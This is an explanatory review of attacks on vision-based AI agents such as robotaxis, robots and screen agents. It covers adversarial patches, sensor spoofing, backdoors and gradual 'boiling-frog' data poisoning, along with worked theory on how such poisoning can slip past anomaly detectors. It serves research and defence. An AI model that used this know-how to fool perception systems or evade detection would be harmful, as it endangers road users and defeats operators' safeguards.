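# Attacks on AI agents that act on what they see: adversarial images, sensor spoofing and gradual data poisoning

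## From camera to action, and where an attacker can interfere

A vision-based agent is a system that chooses actions from images or other optical measurements, with no person approving each action. Examples include driverless taxis, many drones and robots, and screen agents, which are AI programs that operate a computer by reading screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. All of them rely on learned models to interpret images, and slight changes to an input can make these models misread it. Two research groups independently found an effective method for making such changes in 2013, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025). To make an agent act wrongly, an attacker can try to corrupt what it sees or the data it learned from.

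Such agents are now in wide use. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reached 14 cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, according to the regulator's data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). General-purpose language models can control robots too. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports that a chat model with no robotics training can sometimes walk a four-legged robot through a maze or move a plate from a counter to a stove, though models mostly fail when they must control the joints directly.

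### One image through a driving system

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on driving perception, describes the standard design as three modules in a row: perception, planning and control. A frame from the front camera of a car approaching a stop sign would pass through them in that order.

Perception starts with a detector, a neural network that turns pixels into a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. As a first, crude check, most systems ignore boxes that score too low.

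The tracker comes next. It links the boxes from successive frames into one lasting object with a position and a velocity, usually with a Kalman filter, a procedure that predicts where the object should appear in the next frame and then corrects the prediction with the box that the detector delivers. Detectors make mistakes without any attacker's help, so trackers wait before they add or drop anything. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, give commonly recommended settings: a new object enters the list after the detector has found it steadily for 0.2 × *f* frames, and leaves after 2 × *f* frames without a match, where *f* is the number of frames per second. At 30 frames per second that makes 6 frames to get in and 60 to get out. A phantom that flickers for five frames never reaches the planner, and a real sign that the detector loses for a whole second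 stays on the list. (Some commercial cars hold on to a recognised sign for longer still.)

The planner takes the tracked objects, the car's own position and often a map, and computes a path with a speed at each point. If the map shows a stop sign at this junction, the planner has a second source for it. The controller turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. It receives no information about the scene, so it cannot detect that a sign is missing.

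Many vehicles also carry LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which does so with radio waves. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists 13 cameras, four LiDAR units and six radars for Waymo's sixth-generation system, compared with 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no LiDAR for Tesla's, so the same attack has different sensors to overcome on each. How much the extra sensors help depends on where the software merges their data. In late fusion, the software compares separate lists of objects from each sensor, which makes a disagreement easy to spot. In early or mid-level fusion, it blends raw data or intermediate features first, so a disturbance in one stream can affect the combined data before any comparison. Khan and colleagues add that the rule for settling disagreements can itself be attacked. A second sensor also cannot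 check everything. For example, LiDAR may confirm that there is a flat plate on a pole without revealing what is printed on it.

Khan and colleagues stress that each module relies on the correctness of the one before, so a perception error can spread through the system and cause sudden braking or a collision. Lasting errors can do this, but the tracker tends to filter out brief ones unless they move an object instead of erasing it. Jia and colleagues point out that a box in a slightly wrong place can leave a false velocity in the track, which remains after the original error ends. Much of the disagreement over how dangerous these attacks are seems to be about which kind of error an attacker can produce on a real road.

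### Robots and screen agents

Some systems replace these stages with a single model that maps sensor inputs directly to control actions. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) call such a model "end-to-end" in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is an end-to-end model for robots. It takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the plate on the stove", and outputs the movements of the arm.

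Such a network may not produce a list of objects that an engineer could compare with a second sensor, so the checks have to be made outside the network. Force readings from the gripper can show that it closed on nothing. The next camera image shows where the arm went, so the network can correct its course. A second model can also judge each proposed movement before the arm makes it. Berman and colleagues tested language models as supervisors of a VLA. Newer models were better at recognising when a proposed action would fail, but the combination did worse than the VLA alone, except on tasks that the VLA could not do by itself. The trials measured competence, not resistance to attack, and a supervisor that uses the same camera may well be misled by the same image.

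In a closed loop, each action changes what the agent sees next. This gives the agent a chance to recover from a mistake, but it also lets one mistake lead to another, because a car that has drifted half a metre now films the road from the wrong place. *AD²* (2026) found that disturbing intermittent frames was enough to degrade simulated end-to-end driving significantly, so it isn't safe to assume that every system filters out short errors the way a tracker does.

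A screen agent's path is shorter. The program takes a screenshot, a model reads it and picks an action, such as a click at a certain point, and the operating system carries out the action. The cycle then repeats with a new screenshot. The agent usually has no run of sixty frames to smooth over, so a single screenshot can lead to an action, and a click on a payment button, unlike a touch of the brakes, may be final. The available checks are those of ordinary software. The operating system can refuse an action for which the agent's account has no permission, and the agent's own program can block certain sites or hold a purchase until the user confirms it. These checks can limit the damage when the model misreads the screen, but they don't establish whether it read the screen correctly.

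### Three ways in

Suppose someone puts a few stickers on the stop sign and the detector now labels it a speed limit sign, even though the camera is working correctly. Researchers call a change to an image or object an adversarial perturbation if an attacker designed it to make a model err, and an adversarial patch if it is also confined to one region. The attacker must control a surface that the camera will capture. Gupta and Passerone rate the capability needed as low, because a printed patch can be enough. For a screen agent, the surface to control is any part of the display that an outsider can fill, such as an advertisement or a picture in a message.

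In sensor spoofing, the attacker interferes with the sensor instead of the sign, for example by aiming a light at the camera so that the recorded image contains something that isn't on the street. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier survey of 53 papers on driving security, distinguishes physical-world attacks, which modify the environment, from sensor attacks, which exploit the properties of the sensor to inject a wrong measurement. A sensor attacker must control a signal that reaches the sensor from the right place at the right moment. Gupta and Passerone rate the capability needed as medium for LiDAR, which requires a calibrated laser, and medium to high for radar. Replacing the sensor's output after it leaves the sensor is much harder, because the attacker needs access to the vehicle's electronics.

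Data poisoning happens before the car ever meets the sign. Someone slips into the training set a few pictures of stop signs that carry a small mark, with the label "speed limit". The finished detector reads ordinary stop signs correctly and misreads the marked ones. That hidden behaviour is a backdoor, and the mark is its trigger. Gupta and Passerone write the poisoned training set as

*D′* = *D* ∪ Δ, with |Δ| ≤ ε,

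where *D* is the clean data, Δ the examples that the attacker has injected, altered or mislabelled, and ε the attacker's budget. Ruining a model's accuracy across the board typically takes wide access to the data; making it fail on a few chosen inputs can take only a small number of examples. In gradual poisoning the attacker spreads Δ over many updates, so that no single step looks abnormal.

The attacker must control some of the training data and, for a backdoor, also the later scene, so that the camera sees the trigger. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require both kinds of control. Gupta and Passerone class poisoning among the attacks that generally require privileged access to a data or model pipeline. That fits a carmaker's private recordings, but less so a model trained on material from the open internet, which NIST lists among the data that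 attackers can manipulate. In principle, a backdoor has one advantage over a sticker because the detector has learned the error, which may therefore recur in frame after frame and pass the tracker's consistency test.

### What the attacker knows

NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and architecture. Researchers make this strong assumption mainly to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works inside, but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. According to NIST, recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. Submitting that many is easy with an online service but awkward with a car at a junction.

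A transfer attack requires no queries or other access to the target model beforehand. The attacker develops the attack on a substitute model that they control and have full access to, then tries it on the target. They must also control whatever carries the attack into the scene. NIST reports that separately trained models often learn overlapping boundaries between categories, which helps attacks transfer but doesn't guarantee that they will.

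A "white-box" attacker may also know only part of the system. The attacker in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) either knows the victim car's perception model or works from a substitute, and in both cases knows nothing about the tracker, the prediction of other cars' movements or the planner. Shen and colleagues surveyed attacks published up to early 2022 and found that 66.7% assumed white-box knowledge, 24.1% grey-box and 9.3% black-box. Most of that evidence therefore concerns attackers who know much more about the system than an outsider would.

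A digital attack changes the pixel values in the image file or data stream, so the attacker must control the data between the camera and the model. A physical attack changes an object or signal in the world, and the change must still work across different distances, angles and lighting, and within the limits of the camera. Researchers often start with digital attacks because they are easier, but a successful digital attack does not show that a printed copy would work. The two kinds of attack are nearly the same for screen agents, whose scene is already made of pixels. Whoever supplies an image to a web page sets most of those pixels directly, subject to scaling and compression.

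The last pair of terms, targeted and untargeted, describes the attacker's goal. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong result, such as reading "stop" as "speed limit", while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong result. For robots, the terms apply to movement. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines untargeted attacks that destabilise a robot's actions and a targeted attack that manipulates its trajectory. A targeted attack generally requires finer control over the output, but it isn't necessarily more harmful, since a robot arm that flails at random can also hurt someone.

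### A fooled model and a wrong action

An attack succeeds at the component level if it fools the perception model, and at the system level if the whole system then does something wrong, such as running a stop sign, hitting something, or stopping in traffic for no reason.

An attack can score well on single frames and still leave the car's behaviour unchanged. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) puts the braking distance of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour at around 15 metres. If the tracker has picked up the sign by 20 metres, the planner already has a stop on its path, and the patch must then make the detector miss the sign for 60 frames in a row to delete the track. That takes two seconds, in which the car covers about 27 metres, so the attack would have to begin working much earlier, when the patch fills only a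 few pixels. Such a long run of misses is also hard to achieve. If each frame failed independently with probability 0.9, the chance of 60 failures in a row would be 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%; at 0.98 it would be about 30%. These figures are only a rough guide, because neighbouring frames look alike and failures cluster.

A count of missed detections can also understate an attack's effect. The camouflage in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* shifts the estimated position of the attacker's car so that it seems to cut in, and the victim brakes. Because the camouflage doesn't hide the car, the count would record no success.

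Few studies have measured both levels. Shen and colleagues found some form of system-level evaluation in 25.4% of the work they surveyed, and in only 7.4% of the work on camera object detection, the most studied target. *AD²* still describes closed-loop evaluation as rare in research on attacks against automated driving.

All this makes the attack success rate, the figure studies usually report, hard to interpret. It is the share of trials in which an attack reaches its stated goal, but studies define both the trial and the goal differently. One team counts video frames, another counts drives, and a third counts tasks that a robot failed to finish. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) calls a thorough comparison of methods nearly impossible, because existing work uses different datasets, metrics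 and measures of perturbation size.

Testing distance alone can change an attack's measured success rate. In stop-sign measurements by Wang and colleagues, YOLO v2, an older detector, detected an unaltered sign in every frame at 5 to 10 metres, in 31.3% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, and in none beyond 20 metres. A study that counted every missed frame at long range as a successful attack would include misses that happen without any attack.

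System-level rates are also hard to compare. Shen and colleagues argue that they are comparable only when the driving scenario is the same and the metric is calculated the same way. For example, their test platform records both a stopping rate and a violation rate, and a car that stops a metre past the stop line counts towards both.

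## Theory of adversarial images, and what a control loop adds

The theory of adversarial images began with a single picture and a single model, with no tracker, planner or road. Let *x* be the image, written as a list of pixel values, and *y* its correct label. A loss function *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is. It is near zero when the model confidently gives the correct label and large when it confidently gives another. Training changes the model's parameters to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the image to make the loss large:

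maximise *L*(*x* + δ, *y*), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*.

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any one value. If ε is 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can store, nobody would see the difference. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss for a chosen wrong label. For a patch, the constraint usually confines the changes to a region but allows them to be large there.

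### Why tiny changes can flip a label

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Earlier guesses had blamed the networks' extreme irregularity. In a linear model, the score for a label is a weighted sum of the inputs, Σ*wᵢxᵢ*, so changing each input by δᵢ shifts the score by Σ*wᵢ*δᵢ. If no input can change by more than ε, the shift is largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as its weight, which gives a shift of ε × Σ|*wᵢ*|.

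A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. A linear model could multiply each value by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and add the results to get the log-odds that the image shows a stop sign. If an attacker changes every value by 1/255 in whichever direction lowers the log-odds, they fall by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9, which can reduce a probability of 95% to about 5%. If each value changes by the same amount in a random direction, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift is then √150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 0.015, which leaves the probability within a tenth of a percentage point of 95%. A model that stays accurate despite camera noise may therefore still be easy to attack.

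Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although a person could still read the digits. Deep networks are not linear, but designers make many common types behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that an image and its adversarial version lie on different linear pieces of the network. The network also switched between linear pieces more often along the adversarial direction than along a random one. These results rule out the strict version of the linear account. A looser version may survive, since a function can change slope along the way and still add up the effects of thousands of small input changes.

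The linear account also doesn't explain why the weights point where they do. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the answer in the training data. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is clearly above zero, so that it helps predict the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker chooses the worst allowed δ for each image.

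A dog's ears are probably a robust feature. A faint texture that is more common in photographs of dogs may be useful without being robust, because an invisible change to the image can erase it or add one typical of cats. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the model learns to use both kinds of feature. Adversarial training, which adds perturbed images to the training data, discourages reliance on features that aren't robust.

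To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For example, they perturbed an image of a dog slightly until a standard model classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". After doing this for the whole set, they trained a new model on the result and tested it on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the new model reached 63.3% accuracy when they picked the false labels at random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

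A harder version of the experiment addressed the possibility that the perturbations leaked a little visible information about the new class. It gave each class one fixed false label, so a model that learned the visible shapes would be systematically wrong on the test. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the perturbations must have carried patterns that predict the class, even though people do not notice them.

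It is less clear how much of the problem this explains. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial images can have other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the hidden patterns are useful outside supervised classification, where Ilyas and colleagues found them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes perturbations that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights.

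### Transfer between models

Any explanation also has to cover transfer, where an image made to fool one model also fools another, because an outsider who attacks a car rarely has a copy of its network. On the linear account, a perturbation only needs to point in roughly the right direction, and models that learn the same task end up with similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues computed adversarial images on a deep network and showed them to two simpler models. When a linear classifier and the deep network both got an image wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a much less linear network, whose units respond only near particular points. These results support the linear account, though Goodfellow and colleagues say that it does not explain every error that transfers.

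Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to shared predictive patterns. If they are right, the architectures that learn most from the seemingly mislabelled images should also be the easiest to fool with perturbations built on the original network. This held across the five architectures they compared. The two accounts seem largely compatible: the data contain faint patterns that several models learn, and near-linear addition lets small changes to those patterns accumulate.

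A newer explanation is based on superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. This is common, and it makes the directions for different concepts overlap, so pushing along one disturbs others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed in small synthetic networks that this overlap is enough to create adversarial vulnerability. The perturbations that a standard attack found aligned with those they had calculated from the overlap. Models trained on similar data also developed similar overlaps, which would explain why attacks transfer between models. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggests that superposition may be the main cause, but acknowledges that no explanation is widely accepted.

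The cause of a model's weakness affects who can exploit it. An attacker who cannot inspect or query a model can make little use of a weakness peculiar to its weights. If the weakness comes from training data that many models share, it may appear in products from several companies. Someone who prepares a sticker at home for an unknown car depends on a shared weakness of this kind.

### From one image to a printed object

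The linear example shows why a printed copy of a digital perturbation may fail. The shift reaches 5.9 only if every small change lines up with the weight whose sign it matches. When the camera moves, the changes fall on different pixels, and the shift could drop towards the 0.015 that random noise produces. Real networks tolerate some movement, but lighting, blur and the printer's colour errors disturb the match further.

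In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) searched for patterns that work on average over a chosen range of angles, distances, lighting conditions and camera noise, rather than in a single picture. A pattern that relies on one exact viewpoint has a poor average, so the search favours patterns that work from many viewpoints. A wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object, which makes the change easier to see.

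They tested the method with two 3D-printed objects and a classifier whose internals they knew, taking 100 photographs of each object from many viewpoints. The classifier gave an altered turtle the intended label, "rifle", in 82% of the photographs, another wrong label in 16% and the correct label in 2%. It gave an altered baseball the intended label, "espresso", in 59% and the correct label in 10%. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

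So physical adversarial objects exist, and they work without a carefully chosen camera position. However, the result covers only the classifier as a component, because it wasn't controlling anything. Averaging over viewpoints also ignores the order in which the views arrive, which matters once the system includes a tracker.

### An attacker who changes only the observation

Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a* and receives a reward *R*, and the world moves to a new state *s′* with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The value *V* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with the reward at each later step discounted by a further factor γ, slightly below 1.

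Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an attacker who replaces the observed state with a false one, *ŝ*, from a permitted set *B*(*s*). The true state stays as it was. In their illustration, a car receives a slightly wrong position, plans a route that would be safe from there, and hits a wall. The value of a fixed policy under the worst such attacker satisfies

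*V*(*s*) = min over *ŝ* in *B*(*s*) of Σₐ π(*a* | *ŝ*) Σₛ′ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) [*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ*V*(*s′*)].

The false state *ŝ* appears only in the policy. The transition probability *P* and the reward still use the true state *s*, so the attacker can do harm only through the agent's own actions. The term γ*V*(*s′*) means that the worst attacker also plans ahead, and may prefer a slightly wrong action now to a badly wrong one if it leads somewhere the agent can't easily leave. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes this problem from changes to the environment, such as an icy road, and from an opponent who acts in the same world, such as another driver who cuts in. The observation attack is the closer model for a sticker on a sign, because the sticker alters the world slightly but doesn't change the duty to stop or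 the positions of the cars.

An attacker of this kind can change the usual ranking of policies. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give a toy example with three states in which the policy that is best without an attack gets no reward under one, while a policy that acts at random still gets some because it ignores what it observes. They also prove that under attack there may be no single policy that is best from every starting state.

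Their bound limits the loss of value to at most α × *D*, where *D* is the largest difference that a permitted false observation can make to the policy's action probabilities (on a scale from 0 to 1), and α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800, but the total value can't exceed 100, so the bound guarantees something only if *D* stays below about 0.005. If the policy always picks a single action and the attacker can change which one, *D* is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound still suggests a goal for designers, which is a policy that acts almost the same on neighbouring observations.

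### Early attacks on game-playing agents

The first experiments on such agents used Atari video games, in which a policy network reads the screen and chooses a joystick move. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, trained policies for four games with three learning algorithms and then perturbed every frame. A change of at most 0.001 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut the score by half or more. A change this small disappears when the frame becomes an 8-bit image, so the attacker had to alter numbers inside the software. Attacks built on a different policy for the same game were weaker, and those built on a policy from a different learning algorithm were weaker still, though they still lowered the score significantly for most games.

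Two other groups tested whether an attacker must perturb every frame. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, attacked an agent playing Pong, a simple table-tennis game. Perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 times per game, had little effect. Perturbing about 120 frames in which the agent's estimate of its future reward was high had a much larger effect. Reusing one perturbation for ten consecutive frames worked as well as computing a new one for each frame, so in this game the perturbation had to persist but could stay the same from frame to frame.

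Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, explain the timing with the same game. A wrong move does no harm while the ball is far away but loses the point when the ball is about to reach the paddle. Across five Atari games, attacking only the roughly 25% of steps where the agent most strongly preferred one action reduced the score as much as attacking every step. The researchers also tried to steer agents to a chosen situation up to 40 steps ahead, and succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the games. They succeeded less often in the other two, where enemies appear at random and the attacker's predictions were less accurate.

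These were small networks in games with no second sensor, and the attacker could write directly into each frame, so the percentages are a poor guide to current cars or robots. Timing probably matters for them too. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) searched for errors in the list of objects that a simulated car's planner receives. In a left turn, sets of errors with as few as one missed detection made the planner fail, while the usual perception scores stayed high. Lane following was harder to disrupt, and the errors needed there lowered the scores more. An attacker would also have to find an image that causes these errors, which the study did not have to do.

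### How errors can grow

Many robot policies, including those in some self-driving cars, learn by imitating an expert's recorded actions. Suppose such a policy errs with probability *p* per step in situations the expert would have met, and the task has *T* steps. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total number of errors can grow with the square of the task's length, whereas a constant error rate of *p* would give about *pT* errors. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the upper bound as *T*²*p* and note that some tasks do show this growth.

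One wrong action can take the agent into a situation that no demonstration covered, where it may err again, at worst on every remaining step. The limit grows with the square of the task's length because a longer task has more steps where the first mistake can happen and more steps after it that can also go wrong. With *p* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the simple estimate is 0.1 errors and the limit is 10. Doubling *T* to 200 doubles the estimate to 0.2 but quadruples the limit to 40.

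This theory doesn't include an attacker, but a perturbed frame can cause the first mistake, and more mistakes may follow on clean images. How many follow depends on whether the agent can recover. Ross and colleagues proved that total harm grows only linearly with the number of steps if one wrong action does limited harm once the expert takes over, provided that *p* applies to the situations the learner itself gets into. Their training method therefore lets the learner act and asks the expert what the learner should have done in each situation it reached.

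*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the limit need not grow with the square of the task's length, even without this extra help. With a different training objective, the logarithmic loss, the limit grows only linearly if the expert is deterministic and the learner uses one policy at every step. It doesn't grow at all if the total reward also has a fixed range. In the paper's tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse.

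Robot arms and steering wheels are a harder case, because their actions vary continuously and a learner almost never copies them exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that would settle down by itself. The expert's recordings may fit two different systems, and corrections that steady one may destabilise the other. In a simulation built to show this, doing nothing eventually gave smaller errors than every learned policy they tried.

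Their proof covers policies that respond smoothly to the current state alone, with at most a simple kind of randomness. It doesn't cover the many current robot policies that use action chunking, which means they predict a short sequence of actions and carry it out before looking again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that chunking prevents the exponential growth when the system is stable without the policy's feedback. When the system isn't stable, adding noise to the expert's actions while recording can help, because the data then show how to recover from small deviations. Chunking may both help and hurt against an attacker, because frames between two looks have no effect on the robot, but a perturbed frame at the moment of looking influences a whole sequence of movements.

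### How errors can fade

Feedback can also remove an error. Consider a car in the centre of its lane, with a rule that corrects 20% of the perceived offset at each step. An attack makes the camera system report that the car is 0.5 m too far to the left, so the rule steers right. If *xₙ* is the car's true distance to the right of centre after *n* steps, then

*xₙ*₊₁ = *xₙ* − 0.2(*xₙ* − 0.5) = 0.8*xₙ* + 0.1.

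With *x₀* = 0, this gives *xₙ* = 0.5 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ). If the false reading lasts only one frame, the car moves 0.1 m, and each later step removes a fifth of the remaining offset.

| Steps since the attack began | Position under a constant false offset | Position after a one-frame error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| 2 | 0.18 m | 0.08 m |
| 5 | 0.34 m | 0.04 m |
| 10 | 0.45 m | 0.01 m |
| 20 | 0.49 m | 0.001 m |

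The constant error pulls the car towards 0.5 m, where the perceived offset is zero and the rule makes no further correction. Feedback does not reveal the error, because the controller's only information about the lane comes from the corrupted measurement. Feedback does limit the harm, because each new position is a weighted average of the old position and the false offset, so the car never ends up further out than the largest false offset. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 1.8 m wide has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so it would stay in the lane. Similarly, if a drone uses a camera to keep its distance from a person, a lasting error in the perceived distance changes the distance it keeps.

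Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues use a general definition of stability that has the same form. Each step multiplies the effect of a past disturbance by at most a fixed factor below 1, which is 0.8 in this example. A constant push of 0.1 m per step then adds up to at most 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.5 m. If each step instead multiplied the deviation by 1.2, a single error of 0.1 m would grow to about 0.6 m after ten steps and 3.8 m after twenty.

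Stronger corrections do not solve the problem. If the rule corrected 50% of the perceived offset, a one-frame error would fade faster, but it would first move the car 0.25 m, and a constant false offset would take it to 0.48 m in five steps. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) reports a related result, that a system is more vulnerable to attacks that must also evade an anomaly detector if it would diverge quickly without control and if its controller brings it back quickly. A flying drone may well fit that description better than a car on a straight road.

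A control loop also needs time and space to damp an error. A car that drifts 10 cm can steer back, but one that turns across traffic because its detector missed a vehicle may have no chance to correct the mistake.

*KG-ASG* (2026) attacks the traffic situation rather than the image, by generating dangerous behaviour by other simulated vehicles. It notes that success rates are usually lower in a closed loop, where the car under test can brake and steer in response, than when the car follows a recorded or predicted path. The attacker can also use feedback. When the generator could revise a failed scenario in up to five rounds, its success rate against one controller rose from 39% to 53%.

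An attack is harder to measure when its effect grows or fades over time. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which studies driving models that write out their reasoning, notes that averaging the deviation over a whole drive can hide a failure that builds up late, while a single bad moment may be noise. It therefore subtracts the drift that occurs without any attack, and counts an attack as successful only if the remaining deviation, averaged over a continuous stretch of time, is above a threshold. By that standard, the one-frame error in the lane example would probably not count, and the constant error would count if the threshold were below half a metre.

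## Theory of gradual data poisoning

The lane-keeping car in the last example had a fixed rule, and only its measurements were false. If a system keeps updating its rule from new measurements, an attacker can change the rule too. Many systems keep learning because the world changes, and they usually learn from data they have just accepted as normal. Each accepted item slightly shifts the system's standard for what is normal, and the system judges the next item by the shifted standard. An attacker may therefore get it to accept something far outside the original standard by first submitting a series of items, each only slightly unusual when it arrives.

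### The boiling frog

Security researchers call gradual data poisoning a boiling-frog attack, after the fable of a frog that stays in slowly heating water. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested it with data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main nodes. Their attacker controls one node and wants to flood a route with traffic without setting off the network's alarm.

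The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the few patterns behind most of the variation in a set of data. Each week of data contained 2,016 readings of the traffic on 54 links. The detector approximated each reading with four patterns and reported an anomaly if the remainder was large. In the week before the flood, the attacker added irregular extra traffic along the same route. Because PCA picks the patterns that account for the most variation, a detector trained on that week included the extra traffic in its normal patterns, and the flood then left a smaller remainder.

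The detector missed 4% of floods on clean data. In one-week attacks, extra traffic averaging 4% on the links of the route doubled that rate, and 10% raised it to 24%. In the slow attack, the volume grew by 5% a week for three weeks, after which half of the floods went undetected. Those increases compound to about 16%, so the slow attack used no less traffic than the one-week attacks. Its advantage is that traffic changes little from one week to the next. Giving the detector more patterns did not help.

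### How far a running average can move

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector simple enough to analyze exactly. The detector stores *n* data points, each a list of numbers, and computes their average, *c*. It accepts a new point if it lies within a fixed radius *r* of *c*, and then includes that point in the average.

An accepted point lies at most *r* from the centre and makes up about 1/*n* of the average, so it can move the centre by about *r*/*n* at most. Let *D* be the total displacement, measured in radii, after *i* poisoned points. If the detector keeps every point, the store grows and each new point counts for less than the last:

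*D* ≤ 1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*) ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*).

To move the centre by *D*, the attacker therefore needs at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) points, a number that grows exponentially with the distance. If the detector instead keeps the amount of stored data fixed, every poisoned point has the same weight. The best attack then achieves *D* = *i*/*n*, and the attacker needs only *nD* points. With 1,000 points in store at the start, the formulas give these numbers:

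| Displacement, in radii | Poisoned points needed if the detector keeps everything (at least) | Poisoned points needed if it keeps 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 198 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,719 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |

Both columns assume a very strong attacker who knows the algorithm and the current centre, supplies every new point, and can place each one exactly at the edge of the accepted region. However, the attacker can only add points, and the first 1,000 points are clean.

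The first row matters because real attacks can lie close to the data a detector accepts. Kloft and Laskov measured how far 20 kinds of real web attack lay outside the accepted region of a detector trained on normal web requests, and the furthest was about 0.18 radii away. At that distance, a long memory adds only a tenth to the attacker's work. It helps greatly only when the data the attacker wants accepted look very different from normal data. A long memory also makes the detector adapt ever more slowly to legitimate changes in the data, because each new point gets less weight than the last.

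A detector with limited storage must choose which point to drop when a new one arrives. If it drops the oldest point or a random one, the displacement still grows linearly. Dropping the stored point most similar to the new one preserves variety, but in simulations the displacement still grew linearly, and it grew faster when each point consisted of more numbers. This is a bad sign for vision, where networks commonly describe an image with hundreds of numbers. On real web traffic, with 250 stored points, the attacks progressed at about half the theoretical speed but still succeeded after replacing at most 35% of the initial number of points.

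The picture changes if honest data keep arriving too. Suppose the attacker supplies a fraction ν of the new points and the honest ones still centre on the original average. Each step then pushes the centre outwards by ν/*n* on average, while the honest points pull it back by (1 − ν)*D*/*n*. The two balance at

*D* = ν/(1 − ν),

and the expected displacement never exceeds this, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the data gets about 0.05 radii, and one who wants three radii needs 75%.

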